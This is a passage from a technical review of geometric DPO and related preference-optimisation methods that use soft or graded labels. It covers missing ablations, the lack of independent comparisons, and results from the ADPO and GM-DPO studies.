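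The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the geometric average. They don't compare GDPO with versions of DPO that drop pairs with labels near 0.5 or multiply the ordinary DPO loss by $2\hat p - 1$. Afzali and colleagues later found that multiplying the loss this way worked well with labels from small models. If it had matched GDPO here, the benefit would come from giving doubtful pairs less weight, and there would be no particular reason to put the factor inside the logistic function.

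### Independent comparisons

As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have published a comparison that includes geometric DPO. Published results for "GDPO" can refer to other methods. Yao and colleagues use the name for their method of modelling groups' beliefs, and in *MetaGDPO* (2025) the initials stand for Group Direct Preference Optimization.

Several later papers could have included geometric averaging but didn't. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) compares its own method with DPO, cDPO, IPO, rDPO and Dr.DPO. Viano and colleagues also leave geometric averaging out of their comparison of methods that use ratings. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites Furuta and colleagues, but for the cDPO loss rather than geometric averaging.

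Related experiments give mixed support for graded labels. *ADPO* (2025) compares soft and binary labels in 12 synthetic scenarios, with ten random seeds each. Binary labels performed better in seven scenarios and soft labels in five. Binary labels tended to do better under heavy noise, and soft labels did better when the test data differed from the training data. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) also trains on soft labels, which it computes by turning a reward model's scores for two images into a probability.

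The best-controlled of these experiments concerns video captions. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) built 125,000 pairs by inserting errors about how people move into expert-checked captions. An omitted movement counts as less serious than an invented one. The paper's method, GM-DPO, gives pairs with more serious errors a larger weight in the loss and a wider required margin. The paper compared it with DPO, cDPO, IPO and SimPO on three models, with three seeds per setting and three judge models from different companies. GM-DPO scored best on caption accuracy for all three models, 2.0 to 3.4 points above DPO on a scale from −100 to 100. This suggests that training a model with information about how much better one answer is can improve its output. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the better caption was never in doubt, and the experiment doesn't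 test what to do with pairs on which people disagree.
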